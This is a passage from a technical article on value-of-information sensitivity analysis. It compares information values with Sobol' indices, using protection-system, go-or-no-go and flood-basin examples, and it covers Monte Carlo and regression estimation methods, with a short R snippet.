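The first uncertain input is $R_1$, the resistance of System 1. System 1 becomes the best choice once its expected damage falls below €2.84 million, which requires a resistance of at least about 10.3. That is only slightly above the mean of 10 and has a 36% chance of occurring. If the resistance is 11, the expected damage is about €1.4 million, so switching from System 2 to System 1 saves about €1.4 million. Switching can save at most €2.84 million, if System 1 proves so strong that no damage is possible. If it proves weak, the decision-maker buys System 2 as planned and is no worse off for having learned $R_1$.

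$R_2$ matters in the opposite case, when it turns out to be low. The decision-maker was going to buy System 2 anyway, so learning $R_2$ changes the choice only if it is low enough to make System 3 worth its higher price. That happens if $R_2$ is below about 10.6, which has a probability of 7%.

The information value of $R_3$ is exactly zero because System 3 costs €17 million before any damage, while System 2 costs €15.84 million including expected damage. Even a System 3 that could never fail would be the wrong choice. So a rejected option is worth investigating if it is cheap and possibly inadequate, but not if its price alone rules it out.

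An analyst who ran an ordinary sensitivity analysis would probably miss this. Such an analysis normally examines the output for the design that the decision-maker has chosen, and Straub and colleagues show with scatter plots that the damage with System 2 does not depend on $R_1$ at all. The Sobol' index of $R_1$ for that output is therefore zero, so $R_1$ would be ranked last or left out, even though it has the highest information value of any input.

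### The probability of a decision change

Straub and colleagues also propose the probability in the fifth column of the table as a sensitivity measure of its own:

$$DC_i=\Pr\big(a^*(X_i)\neq a^*\big).$$

Calculating the information value already gives the probability that learning an input would change the decision, because the analyst has to find the best decision for each possible value of the input. The paper reports that this probability is useful in practice for explaining results. A decision-maker who hears that learning $C_F$ has a 1% chance of changing the choice will more readily accept not knowing $C_F$. The paper still treats the information value as the more relevant measure in decision theory.

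The top two rows of the table show why Felli and Hazen objected to measures of this kind. The probabilities for $M$ and $R_1$ are practically the same, but $R_1$ is worth over a third more.

The reason is that a high $R_1$ reduces the damage only for System 1, while a low $M$ reduces it for both systems. If tests show that System 1 is very strong, its expected damage almost disappears while System 2's stays at €0.84 million, so the saving can approach €2.84 million. If the load is centred far lower than expected, the expected damage almost disappears for both systems, and the saving can't exceed the €2 million difference in price.

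Learning $M$ can also change the decision in the other direction. System 1 is the best choice if $M$ is below about 7, which has a probability of 31%, and System 3 is best if $M$ is above about 9, which has a probability of 7%. If we integrate the gains over the two ranges, about three-quarters of the value of learning $M$ comes from the low range. Research into the load is therefore more likely to save money on protection than to reveal a need for more of it, although the average gain is larger when more is needed.

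The failure cost $C_F$ is very uncertain but hardly affects the choice between the systems. Its standard deviation is a third of its mean, so it strongly affects the forecast of damage, but it multiplies the damage of all three systems by the same factor. Given the expected damages above, System 1 becomes a better choice than System 2 only if $C_F$ is below about €13 million, and System 3 does so only if $C_F$ is above about €83 million. The combined probability of these two ranges is about 1%, and most of that probability lies close to the thresholds, where switching gains little.

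### Choosing the capacity freely

Many decisions have a continuous range of options, such as the dose of a drug, the release of water from a reservoir or the dimensions of a structural element (Friedli, Straub and Weidinger, *Sensitivity Measures for Continuous Actions*). In the continuous version of the example, the decision-maker can choose any positive mean resistance $a$. The price is $a+3$ million euros, so mean resistances of 10, 12 and 14 cost the same as before.

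The actual resistance is $a\,X_R$, where $X_R$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. This single factor replaces the three separate resistances, so learning its value would improve the design at every capacity.

The best choice now is $a=11.9$, with an expected total of €15.98 million. This is worse than the €15.84 million of System 2, even though the decision-maker has more freedom, because the resistance is more uncertain, which increases the expected damage. The standard deviation of the resistance was 1 in System 2, whereas here it is 10% of the mean, or 1.19 at the optimum.

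A decision-maker with a perfect model would know $M$, $X_R$ and $C_F$ but not the load. An extra unit of $a$ costs €1 million and reduces the damage by $C_FX_R$ whenever the load exceeds the resistance. At the best capacity the two balance:

$$C_F X_R\cdot\Pr(S>aX_R\mid M)=\text{€1 million}.$$

Solving this for $a$ with the Gumbel distribution, and writing $C_F$ in millions of euros, gives the formula in the paper:

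$$a^*=\frac{1}{X_R}\left(M-\ln\!\left[-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{1}{C_F X_R}\right)\right]\right).$$

With all three inputs at their means, the best capacity is 10.9. Someone without the perfect model chooses 11.9. This safety margin of one unit, which comes from not knowing the inputs, costs €1 million and accounts for almost all of the EVPM of €1.04 million in this version. With a perfect model, the capacity would average about 10.9 and the expected damage about €1.0 million, hardly less than the €1.1 million expected now. Research here would mainly make the structure cheaper, with about the same expected damage.

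If the decision-maker knew the load as well, they would build exactly the resistance needed, $a=S/X_R$, and have no damage. This would cost about €11.2 million on average, which makes the EVPI about €4.8 million, more than four times the EVPM. In the version with three systems, the EVPI was two and a half times the EVPM.

| Input | Information value (€) | Share of EVPM | Share of EVPI | Sobol' index |
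|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance factor $X_R$ | 492,000 | 47% | 10% | 30% |
| Centre of the load, $M$ | 404,000 | 39% | 8% | 26% |
| Failure cost $C_F$ | 61,000 | 6% | 1% | 2% |

Straub and colleagues calculated the Sobol' indices with the capacity fixed at 11.9 and the load averaged out. They observe that the indices rank the inputs in the same order as the fractions of the EVPM but are consistently lower. Much of the gap comes from interactions. The expected damage is roughly a product of one factor per input, so a weak structure leads to far more damage if the load is also centred high. The remaining 42% of the variance, after the three indices account for 58%, cannot be attributed to any single input. The three fractions of the EVPM add up to 92%.

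When each column is rescaled to add up to 100%, the fractions for $X_R$, $M$ and $C_F$ are 51%, 42% and 6%, and the Sobol' indices are 52%, 45% and 3%. So the indices give roughly the right relative importance for the two main inputs. They do much better here than in the go-or-no-go example, because a freely chosen capacity is like a guess, in that even a small correction to the forecast improves it.

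This also explains why the value of information about the failure cost rises from €2,000 to €61,000. With $M$ and $X_R$ at their means, the best capacity is 10.5 if $C_F$ is €20 million and 11.2 if it is €40 million. Neither cost would have changed the choice between the three systems. The probability of a decision change is not useful here because almost any new knowledge changes the best capacity by some amount, so the probability is close to 100% for all three inputs. Straub and colleagues define that measure only for separate options.

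The same contrast appears in Straub and colleagues' earlier paper, for the component whose inputs are its resistance, its load and two model errors. When the choice was between keeping the component and replacing it, the model error in the resistance accounted for 0.5% of the summed information values if replacement cost €100,000, and 10% if it cost €1 million. When the engineers could instead choose the component's strength freely, that error accounted for 6% or 7% at the two prices considered for each unit of extra strength.

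## Computing the benchmark from simulations

In the example with three protection systems, the average damage over the random load is a simple integral. Most models offer no such shortcut, and the analyst has to work from random samples. The EVPI is then the easier benchmark to compute, although it assumes more knowledge than the EVPM:

1. Draw $N$ samples of all the inputs, epistemic and aleatory.
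2. Calculate the utility of every option in every sample.
3. Average each option's utility over the samples. The option with the highest average is the best decision now, $a^*$.
4. In each sample, find the option with the highest utility and subtract the utility of $a^*$.
5. Average these differences.

Step 4 only requires picking the largest of a few numbers, because nothing is uncertain once a sample fixes every input. Computing the EVPM requires finding the best option given the epistemic inputs alone, when the outcome is still random. Suppose a sample of the go-or-no-go example has an average effect $\theta_1+\theta_2$ of 0.8 and noise of −4, so that going ahead pays −3.2. Someone with perfect information would stop and save 3.2, while someone with a perfect model would know only the 0.8, go ahead and gain nothing from the model. The sample gives the payoff of −3.2, but the analyst has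 to find the average effect of 0.8 some other way.

If a formula or a quick calculation can average the utilities over the randomness, the analyst can use those averages in step 2, and the same five steps give the EVPM.

### The two-loop method

Without a formula, the direct approach is to simulate the average:

1. Draw one set of values for all the epistemic inputs.
2. Hold them fixed, draw the aleatory inputs $n$ times, and average the utility of each option over the $n$ draws.
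3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 $K$ times, and average the recorded numbers.
5. Average each option's utility over all $K\times n$ draws, and subtract the highest of these averages from the result of step 4.

Steps 1 and 4 make up the outer loop, and step 2 is the inner loop. For the information value of a single input, the outer loop draws only that input and the inner loop draws everything else, including the other epistemic inputs.

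The method needs $K\times n$ model runs for each option, unless one run covers them all. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, describe a typical health model that simulates 10,000 patients to get one average. With 1,000 outer and 1,000 inner draws, that comes to ten billion simulated patients, though the paper gives 100 billion. They add that inputs are often correlated, in which case the inner loop has to sample from a conditional distribution that may be hard to construct.

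### When the inner loop is too short

A short inner loop makes the EVPM too large. In the go-or-no-go example, the average payoff over $n$ inner draws is

$$\theta_1+\theta_2+\bar\varepsilon,\qquad \bar\varepsilon\sim N(0,\,9/n),$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is whatever noise the $n$ draws have failed to cancel. Step 3 picks the better of this average and zero, as if $\bar\varepsilon$ were part of what a perfect model reveals. The true EVPM comes from a quantity with mean 1 and variance 1, but the simulated quantity has variance $1+9/n$. With enough outer draws, the estimate therefore settles at

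$$V\big(\sqrt{1+9/n}\big)\quad\text{instead of}\quad V(1)=0.083,$$

where $V(s)=s\,\varphi(1/s)-\Phi(-1/s)$ as before. With $n=1$ the variance is 10 and the answer is exactly the EVPI.

The same thing happens to the information values. For $\theta_1$ the inner loop averages over $\theta_2$ as well as the noise, so the simulated variance is $0.8+9.2/n$ instead of 0.8. For $\theta_2$ it is $0.2+9.8/n$ instead of 0.2.

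| Inner draws $n$ | EVPM | Value of $\theta_1$ | Value of $\theta_2$ | $\theta_1$, share of EVPM | $\theta_2$, share of EVPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.118 | 90% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 75% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.002 | 71% | 3% |
| Exact | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 71% | 2% |

With nine inner draws, $\theta_2$ appears to be worth more than half of the EVPM. The relative error is largest for the least important inputs, so a short inner loop makes all the inputs look similarly important. If the analyst instead divides exact information values by a simulated EVPM, the shares are too low. With nine draws, the share for $\theta_1$ is 30% instead of 71%.

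These lines of R, a free programming language for statistics, reproduce the EVPM column:

```r
K <- 1e5
n <- 9
effect <- rnorm(K, 1, 1)
noise  <- matrix(rnorm(K * n, 0, 3), K)
avg    <- effect + rowMeans(noise)
mean(pmax(0, avg)) - max(0, mean(avg))
```

With `n` set to 1, 9 and 100, the answers should fall within about 0.01 of 0.824, 0.200 and 0.094.

In a real model the exact answer is unknown, but doubling the number of inner draws, $n$, gives an estimate of the error. For large $n$ the error is roughly proportional to $1/n$ (about $1.09/n$ in the example), so doubling $n$ roughly halves it. The example gives 0.0942 with 100 draws and 0.0888 with 200. The drop of 0.0054 is about as large as the remaining error, and subtracting it from 0.0888 gives 0.083. If the estimate moves noticeably when $n$ doubles, the inner loop is too short.

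Strong and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two drugs, where the exact value of learning two effectiveness inputs was £248. They gave each method 10,000 model runs. The upward bias was £131 with 10 inner draws, £14 with 100, and £1.40 with 1,000. But 1,000 inner draws left only 10 outer draws, and the standard error rose to £140, so a two-loop estimate with a small budget is either biased or too noisy to use.

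For the EVPM of the go-or-no-go example, keeping the bias below 1% takes about 1,300 inner draws per outer draw, and keeping the standard error at 1% takes about 100,000 outer draws, for a total of 130 million inner draws. According to Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, the number of draws needed grows with the inverse cube of the error allowed, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

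Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, reduce this to a factor of four with multilevel Monte Carlo. They start with the biased estimate from one inner draw, which takes little computation, and then estimate the corrections from moving to 2, 4, 8 and more draws. In the go-or-no-go example the first level gives 0.824 and the corrections are −0.305, −0.192, −0.114, −0.063 and so on, bringing the sum to 0.083. The corrections for long inner loops vary little from one outer draw to the next, so the levels that take the most computation need only a few outer draws. Goda (2016), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, had used the same idea to remove the bias altogether.

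Multilevel Monte Carlo does not always save samples. In a depression-treatment model, Fang and colleagues needed 787 million samples with two plain loops and 110 million with multilevel Monte Carlo to value one pair of correlated inputs. For the costs and quality-of-life inputs, the plain method needed 13 million and the multilevel one 23 million. Spreading the outer draws evenly over the input space, rather than at random, reduced these to 8 million and 5 million. Analysts can test such code on a small two-drug problem with a known answer of 538, as *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (2025) does for a newer alternative to the two loops.

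### Fitting a curve instead

Regression avoids the inner loop. Strong and colleagues start from the fact that each sampled utility equals its average given the epistemic inputs, plus an error with mean zero. The average is an unknown function of the epistemic inputs, and the samples are noisy observations of it, so a curve fitted through them estimates the function. Nearby samples do the work of the inner draws. In steps:

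1. Draw $N$ samples of all the inputs.
2. Calculate the utility of every option in every sample.
3. For each option, fit a smooth function $\hat u(x_{\mathrm{ep}},a)$ of the epistemic inputs to its sampled utilities.
4. In each sample $k$, find the option $a_k$ with the highest fitted utility.
5. Average the gain from choosing $a_k$ instead of $a^*$.

Fitting the curve against one input instead of all the epistemic inputs gives that input's information value without rerunning the model.

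Straub and colleagues offer two versions of step 5 in their 2025 paper. The *curve estimate* reads the gain off the fitted functions:

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\hat u\big(x_{\mathrm{ep}}^{(k)},a_k\big)-\hat u\big(x_{\mathrm{ep}}^{(k)},a^*\big)\Big].$$

The *sample estimate* uses the curve only to choose, and takes the gain from the utilities that the model produced:

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[u\big(x^{(k)},a_k\big)-u\big(x^{(k)},a^*\big)\Big].$$

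Straub and colleagues prefer the sample estimate, because an error in the curve then matters only if it leads to choosing the wrong option. They used it with 100,000 samples for the three protection systems.

A deliberately bad fit shows how much the curve and sample estimates can differ. The expected damage with System 1 falls steeply and then flattens out as its resistance $R_1$ rises. Suppose the analyst fits a straight line to it. The line drops by about €4 million per metre and predicts negative damage for resistances above about 11.3 metres. The curve estimate of the information value of $R_1$ is then roughly €710,000, while the true value is €459,000. The sample estimate is closer, at about €420,000, because the line still leads to the right choice of system for most values of $R_1$.

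The drawback of the sample estimate is that the individual utilities contain all the noise. In the go-or-no-go example, where a straight line is the right shape for the curve, the standard error of the EVPM with 10,000 samples is about 0.009 for the curve estimate and 0.012 for the sample estimate. Both are large relative to the EVPM of 0.083. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the EVPM would take 1.2 million samples with the curve estimate, which is still a hundredth of what the two loops needed.

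Both versions can be too high if the curve is too flexible. A curve that passes through every sampled utility fits all the noise as if it were an effect of the epistemic inputs, and both estimates then equal the EVPI, as with a single inner draw. Fitting the curve to one half of the samples and applying the sample estimate to the other half avoids this. No rule for choosing an option from the epistemic inputs can do better on average than a perfect model, so on average this estimate is no higher than the true value. The same approach works with two loops. In the go-or-no-go example, using 100 inner draws to choose the option and another 100 to value it gives 0.072. The ordinary method gives 0.094, and the true value, 0.083, lies between the two.

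Flexible curves can produce large errors, as Fang and colleagues' depression model shows. For the six costs and quality-of-life inputs, Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth random function, gave a value of 557. The reference value was 287, and the EVPI of the whole model was about 575. A curve that followed the noise would be expected to give an estimate this close to the EVPI. The method's error estimate was 0.8. A related method gave 547, and in that case a standard plot of the residuals did indicate a poor fit.

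Regression was used for this purpose before these papers. Chávez and Henrion (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (a 1994 conference paper reposted in 2013), fit a linear function to the utilities of the best and second-best options and assume that the difference is normal. Their final integral is the $V(s)$ used above, so their method is exact for the go-or-no-go example. It would fail for the three protection systems, where the two best options are Systems 2 and 3. $R_1$ affects neither of them, so the method would give the most valuable input an information value of zero. Chávez and Henrion acknowledge the restriction to two options and refer to an extension.

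### Software for many inputs at once

Computing the EVPM requires fitting a curve in all the epistemic inputs together, which is harder than fitting a curve in one. Strong and colleagues' quicker method, a generalised additive model, builds the curve from short polynomial pieces. If all $m$ inputs may interact and each needs four pieces, the model has $4^m$ coefficients to estimate. Five inputs give 1,024 coefficients, and seven give over 16,000, which is more than their 10,000 samples could support. Their Gaussian process method can handle more inputs but took about three minutes, compared with one second for the additive model.

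In 2025 Straub and colleagues knew of no library that could do the analysis automatically for about ten inputs. The R package *voi* now covers much of this. *Calculate the expected value of partial perfect information from a decision-analytic model*, its manual page, describes the function `evppi`, which takes a table of sampled inputs, a table of utilities with one column per option, and the names of the inputs to learn. Naming all the epistemic inputs as one group gives the EVPM. The group must not include aleatory inputs, because they move the result towards the EVPI. The function uses an additive model for up to four inputs and a Gaussian process for more. For large groups, the manual recommends a third method, `bart`, which adds up many small decision trees. The package was still current in November 2026, when CRAN (2026), the main archive of R software, was checking version 1.0.3.

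Its source code, in *evppi npreg*, computes the curve estimate, so an analyst who prefers the sample estimate has to calculate it separately. Its standard errors reflect uncertainty about the coefficients of the fitted curve but not about the curve's form, so they would not have revealed the error in the depression model. I would run at least two of the methods and distrust the result if they disagree.

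### Choosing from a continuous range

When the decision is a capacity or a dose, there is no list of options to run the model for. Straub and colleagues propose to treat the decision as one more random input:

1. In each sample, draw the decision $a$ at random from a range that includes every value that could turn out to be best.
2. Run the model once with the sampled inputs and that $a$.
3. Fit a smooth surface to the utility as a function of the epistemic inputs and $a$.
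4. For each sample, hold the epistemic inputs at their sampled values and find the $a$ at which the surface is highest.
5. Average the gain over the best decision now.

In the continuous version of the protection example, Straub and colleagues drew the capacity evenly between 4 and 20. The surface has to be smooth in $a$, which rules out a moving average. It also has to be free of false peaks, because step 4 will find them. Straub and colleagues leave the choice of a reliable smoothing method to future work.

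The sample estimate is less convenient here, because the model has not yet run at the capacity that step 4 picks. The analyst must either run it again for every sample or accept the curve estimate. Further runs are unnecessary if the capacity affects only the utility and not the model's output. With a squared penalty, the best $a$ is simply the fitted average of the output $Y$, so there is no surface to search. With the lopsided penalty for designs, in which too little capacity costs more than too much, the best choice is

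$$a=\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma Y}\mid X_{\mathrm{ep}}\big],$$

which requires one fitted curve, for $e^{\gamma Y}$.

The alternative is a grid of fixed designs. In their earlier paper, Straub and colleagues tried this on the component with uncertain resistance and load. They needed at least six designs for accurate information values, but three gave a rough idea of the shares (36% for the load; the exact value is 41%). For the wind-turbine foundation they used 201 diameters and ran a separate simulation for each. They also tried replacing the model with a fast approximation, which had to be accurate over a much wider range of inputs than the approximations engineers normally use for failure probabilities.

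### Rare failures

The two-loop method works especially badly when the output is a rare failure. If the failure probability is 1% and the inner loop has 100 draws, 37% of the inner loops will contain no failure, and the rest will give an estimate of 1% or more. Regression has a similar problem, since nearly all the samples show no failure.

The earlier paper by Straub and colleagues gets round this by working backwards from the failures. Let $F$ be the event of failure, $p_F$ its overall probability, $f(x_i)$ the density of an input and $f(x_i\mid F)$ its density among the samples that failed. By Bayes' rule,

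$$\Pr(F\mid X_i=x_i)=\frac{f(x_i\mid F)}{f(x_i)}\,p_F.$$

An input value that is twice as common among the failures as in general doubles the failure probability. The procedure for a choice between repairing and doing nothing is:

1. Run any simulation that estimates $p_F$, and keep the samples that failed.
2. Smooth the histogram of $X_i$ among those samples to get $f(x_i\mid F)$.
3. Calculate $\Pr(F\mid X_i=x_i)$ from the formula.
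4. Find the values $x_i$ for which this probability lies on the other side of the repair threshold, which is the cost of repair divided by the cost of failure.
5. Over those values, average the difference between the expected cost of failure and the cost of repair, weighted by $f(x_i)$.

The model does not have to run again after step 1. For example, the component's mean resistance is equally likely to be 45 or 55, and its overall failure probability is 0.54%. About 95% of the failed samples will have a mean of 45, so the failure probability given 45 is $0.95/0.5\times0.54\%$, or about 1%. If a failure costs €1 million and a repair €8,000, the engineers should not repair now, but they should if they learn that the mean is 45. Repairing in that case saves about €2,000, and it happens half the time, so the information value is about €1,000. The mean resistance is the only epistemic input, so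 this is also the EVPM.

To test the method, Straub and colleagues used the component with four independent inputs, which fails with probability 0.74% and for which they could calculate the exact information values. They repeated the estimate 100 times with 100 failed samples and 100 times with 1,000:

| Input | Average error, 100 failures | Scatter, 100 failures | Average error, 1,000 failures | Scatter, 1,000 failures |
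|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | −2% | 6.0% | −2% | 2.3% |
| Resistance | −3% | 7.1% | −1% | 3.2% |
| Model error in the load | −3% | 7.9% | −1% | 3.2% |
| Model error in the resistance | −3% | 22.4% | 0% | 8.3% |

The scatter is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. Straub and colleagues consider 100 independent failures sufficient for this example. At this failure probability, plain simulation needs about 13,500 runs to produce them.

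The result may not carry over to harder cases. The 10,000 failed samples for the foundation depended on one another, because the efficient method for generating failures derives each sample from an earlier one. The three largest information values scattered by 16% to 26% with the expensive repair, and the values for the two soil inputs scattered by more than 100% with the cheap one. With the cheap repair, only input values that make failure very unlikely would change the decision, and few of the failed samples have such values.

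For the EVPM, Bayes' rule requires the joint density of all the epistemic inputs among the failures. This is manageable with one or two inputs, but with many, like the foundation's 82 soil variables, it is probably better to calculate the failure probability for each sampled set of epistemic values, replacing the inner loop with a method designed for rare events.

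## Reading and reporting the fraction

Analysts often report an input's information value to decision-makers as a single figure, such as "input A has a relative information value of 40%". If the benchmark is the EVPM, this means that the expected gain from learning only A exactly before deciding is 40% of the expected gain from learning every epistemic input exactly.

A project small enough to check by hand gives this figure. It pays $0.75+A+B$ million euros, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Staying out pays 0. The project's expected payoff is 0.75 million euros, so the best decision now is to go ahead.

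- Someone who learns only $A$ stays out if $A=-1$, because the expected payoff is then −0.25. This happens half the time, so the information value of $A$ is €125,000.
- Someone who learns both inputs stays out if both are $-1$, which avoids a loss of 1.25. This happens a quarter of the time, so the EVPM is €312,500.

The fraction for $A$ is 40%, and by symmetry so is the fraction for $B$. The other 60% also has an exact meaning:

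$$\mathrm{EVPM}=V_A+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{value of learning the other epistemic inputs once } A \text{ is known}\big].$$

In the example, $B$ alone is worth 40% of the EVPM, but it is worth 60% to someone who already knows $A$.

The 40% is neither a share of the uncertainty nor a probability. $A$ accounts for half of the variance in the payoff, and learning $A$ changes the decision half the time. The fraction and the chance of a decision change can be close by accident, as they are for the centre of the load in the example with three protection systems (36.5% and 37%).

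The fraction also doesn't justify paying for a study, because the cost has to be compared with the €125,000 that learning $A$ exactly would be worth. A study of $A$ that costs €200,000 isn't worth buying, although $A$ accounts for 40% of the value research could achieve. One that costs €50,000 may be, depending on how accurately it would reveal $A$.

### Why the fractions need not add up to 100%

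Changing the fixed part of the payoff changes the sum of the fractions:

| Expected payoff (€ million) | Value of $A$ alone | Value of $B$ alone | EVPM | Sum of the two fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 133% |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |

The sum exceeds 100% when learning any one of several inputs could settle the same choice. With an expected payoff of 0, the two options are tied, and learning either input breaks the tie. Learning the other input then adds no value, because it can at worst restore the tie. The sum therefore counts the whole gain twice, once for each input.

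The values of learning each input separately add up to less than their joint value when no input can change the decision alone. With an expected payoff of 1, bad news about $A$ reduces the expected payoff to 0, which is no worse than staying out. The project is a mistake only if the news about both inputs is bad, so the whole gain comes from learning them together. Straub and colleagues call information values superadditive in this case and subadditive when the separate values add up to more than the joint value.

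Their earlier paper on structural reliability contains a large overshoot that is easy to miss. The component with four independent inputs fails with probability 0.74%. Failure costs 100 million and replacing the component costs 1 million, so the engineers should keep it. The paper lists the information values as 349, 454, 131 and 349, without a unit. Calculated as for the wind-turbine foundation, the EVPI is

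$$0.0074\times(100-1)\text{ million}\approx 733{,}000.$$

The listed values must be in thousands, and recalculating them from the paper's formulas confirms this. Taken literally, they would make the most valuable input worth less than a thousandth of the EVPI, which is too low. For example, if the engineers learn that the load is 60, where the average is 40, the failure probability rises to about 4.4%, and replacing the component saves about 3.4 million. There is a 15% chance that the load is above about 50, which is high enough to justify replacement.

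| Input | Value | Share of EVPI, replacement costs 1 million | Share of EVPI, replacement costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 454,000 | 62% | 41% |
| Resistance | 349,000 | 48% | 21% |
| Model error in the load | 349,000 | 48% | 21% |
| Model error in the resistance | 131,000 | 18% | 0.4% |
| Sum | 1,283,000 | 175% | 84% |

The second column is for a replacement cost of 1 million. The last column comes from applying the paper's formulas to the cheaper replacement, for which Straub and colleagues report only shares of the sum. If the engineers can learn all four inputs, the EVPI here is also the EVPM.

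The sum is so high in the third column because keeping the component has an expected cost of 740,000, not far below the cost of replacing it, so bad news about almost any input would justify replacement. When replacement costs only 100,000, the engineers should replace the component now. They would keep it only if new information cut the failure probability to less than a seventh of its current value, and learning the model error in the resistance alone almost never does that.

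Adding the 48% for the resistance to the 18% for its model error overestimates the value of a strength test. Measuring the component's actual strength reveals the two together, and their joint value is about 401,000, or 55% of the EVPI, while the separate fractions add up to 66%. An analyst can't derive the value of a group from the fractions for single inputs and has to calculate it separately, treating the group as one input.

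### When the benchmark is small or zero

The fraction doesn't show how large the EVPM is, so two inputs with the same fraction can have very different values. In the go-or-no-go example, $\theta_2$ is worth 45% of the EVPM if the expected payoff is 0, and $\theta_1$ is worth 46% if the expected payoff is 2. If payoffs are in millions of euros, $\theta_2$ is worth about €178,000 in the first case and $\theta_1$ about €4,000 in the second. A €50,000 survey could be worth buying in the first case but would not be in the second.

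The fraction is undefined in the Swiss repository study because its denominator is zero. Straub and colleagues found that the rock uplift rate could not change the choice of Nördlich Lägern. They also examined a parameter that controls how deep a glacier can cut into certain rock layers there. It affects only that region, which had the lowest probability of exposure for every value of the parameter. They then looked at the uplift rate together with the base level, the elevation down to which the river can erode. A high uplift rate with a low base level makes exposure much more likely in all three regions, and the joint information value was again zero. They conclude that the information value of all the uncertain factors is zero, and that the model is informative enough for this criterion.

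A list of zeros for single inputs cannot support that conclusion. In the last row of the table of payoffs, learning $A$ alone or $B$ alone is worth nothing, yet the EVPM is €250,000. The EVPM is the group value of all the epistemic inputs, so it shows whether any research could matter. Straub and colleagues do not report it for the repository. If the EVPM is zero, the analyst should say that the decision is settled under the model and give no fractions.

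Simulated results make this harder because they are rarely exactly zero. At the upper end of the glacial parameter's range, Nördlich Lägern seems to lose its lead, which Straub and colleagues attribute to statistical noise. A program that didn't account for the noise would report a tiny information value and a tiny EVPM, and their ratio could be 5% or 90%. An analyst should therefore not calculate the fraction unless the EVPM is clearly larger than its own sampling error.

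### The flood basin on the Danube

Straub and colleagues' other application is a hypothetical decision on whether to build a detention basin on the Bavarian Danube to hold part of a flood's peak. Construction and maintenance would cost €41.8 million. Over 100 years, with future damage discounted at 2% a year, the basin would reduce expected damage by €48.5 million. The expected net benefit is €6.8 million, allowing for rounding, so the best decision now is to build.

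They drew 200 sets of values for the 14 epistemic inputs and simulated 3,600 floods for each set, which makes 720,000 runs. Ruf, Hoffmann and Straub (2025), in *A Fluvial Flood Risk Model for Quantifying the Benefit of Mitigation Measures*, describe a later version of the model that takes 0.76 seconds per run. At that speed, 720,000 runs take about six days. Straub and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the 200 net benefits for each input and calculated the information values from the lines. They list three of the 14 inputs:

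| Input | Information value | Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a proportion of direct damage | €215,000 | 34% |
| Height of the dike crests | €200 | 5% |
| Discharge coefficient for the flow through a breach | €0 | 1% |

Surveying the dike crests would be pointless for this decision because perfect information about them is worth only €200, although their Sobol' index of 5% might persuade someone to do it. Perfect information about indirect damage is worth €215,000, which is the most anyone should spend studying it to decide about this basin.

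Neither the Danube study nor the Swiss one reports an EVPM, although the 2025 paper that contains them proposes it. For the Danube, the published figures allow a rough estimate if the net benefit is approximately normal across the epistemic inputs, so that the formula for $V$ in the go-or-no-go example applies. With a mean net benefit of €6.8 million, the information value of €215,000 for indirect damage implies that learning this input would shift the expected net benefit with a standard deviation of about €5.1 million. Since indirect damage accounts for 34% of the variance, the standard deviation from all the inputs together is $5.1/\sqrt{0.34}$, or about €8.7 million. The EVPM is then about €1.1 million, and learning the indirect damage is worth about 20% of that.

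As a check, the same calculation for the dike crests gives about €120, close to the reported €200. The EVPM estimate is probably too high, though, because any noise left over from the 3,600 floods counts towards the variance.

The discount rate has a dramatic effect on these values. At 1% a year, the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million, and Straub and colleagues find that all 14 information values drop to zero. (They note that the exact values are slightly positive but negligible.) The values are largest at a rate of about 2.5%, where building and not building are equally good. The Sobol' indices stay the same throughout, because the discount rate multiplies the uncertain benefit by a constant and leaves the shares of its variance alone. Extending the rough estimate to the other rates gives:

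| Discount rate | Expected net benefit | Value of indirect damage | EVPM | Fraction | Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €27.7 million | less than €200 | €70,000 | 0.3% | 34% |
| 2% | €6.8 million | €215,000 | €1.1 million | 20% | 34% |
| 2.5% | about 0 | €1.7 million | €3.0 million | 58% | 34% |

The fraction goes from almost nothing to more than half while the flood model and its inputs stay the same. The first row depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, because it concerns rare cases in which the benefit is far below its mean. But it illustrates the danger in the Swiss case, which is that each input could be worth almost nothing on its own while all of them together are still worth something.

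In the later version, Ruf and colleagues report Sobol' indices for 13 epistemic inputs. Indirect damage again has the largest index, at 34%, followed by business interruption at 16%. They consider the information value more suitable for showing how an uncertainty affects a decision, but they don't report one, and they describe their results as preliminary. In the open review of *A Fluvial Flood Risk Model for Quantifying the Benefit of Mitigation Measures* (2025), an anonymous referee questioned the straight-line assumption behind the indices, because the true relationship may be curved and better methods are easy to use.

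The objection also applies to the information values, which Straub and colleagues calculated from straight lines. It probably doesn't affect the €215,000, because the model calculates indirect damage as a proportion of direct damage, so the expected net benefit changes linearly with that proportion if the inputs are independent. For the dike heights, a curve could give a different answer, but the value would have to rise several hundredfold before a survey became worth considering.

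### What a feasible study is worth

The information value is an upper limit, and the expected value of sample information is what a particular amount of data would bring. Straub and colleagues calculate it for the three protection systems, where the centre of the load, $M$, is worth €336,000 and the decision-maker can learn about it only from records of past loads. They treat the records as one more uncertain input:

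1. Start from the existing samples of all the inputs, each of which contains a value of $M$.
2. For each sample, draw $n$ loads $S_1,\dots,S_n$ at random from the load distribution centred on that sample's $M$.
3. Summarise these loads in one number, $Z=\sum_i e^{-S_i}$. For this distribution, $Z$ contains everything that the $n$ loads can reveal about $M$.
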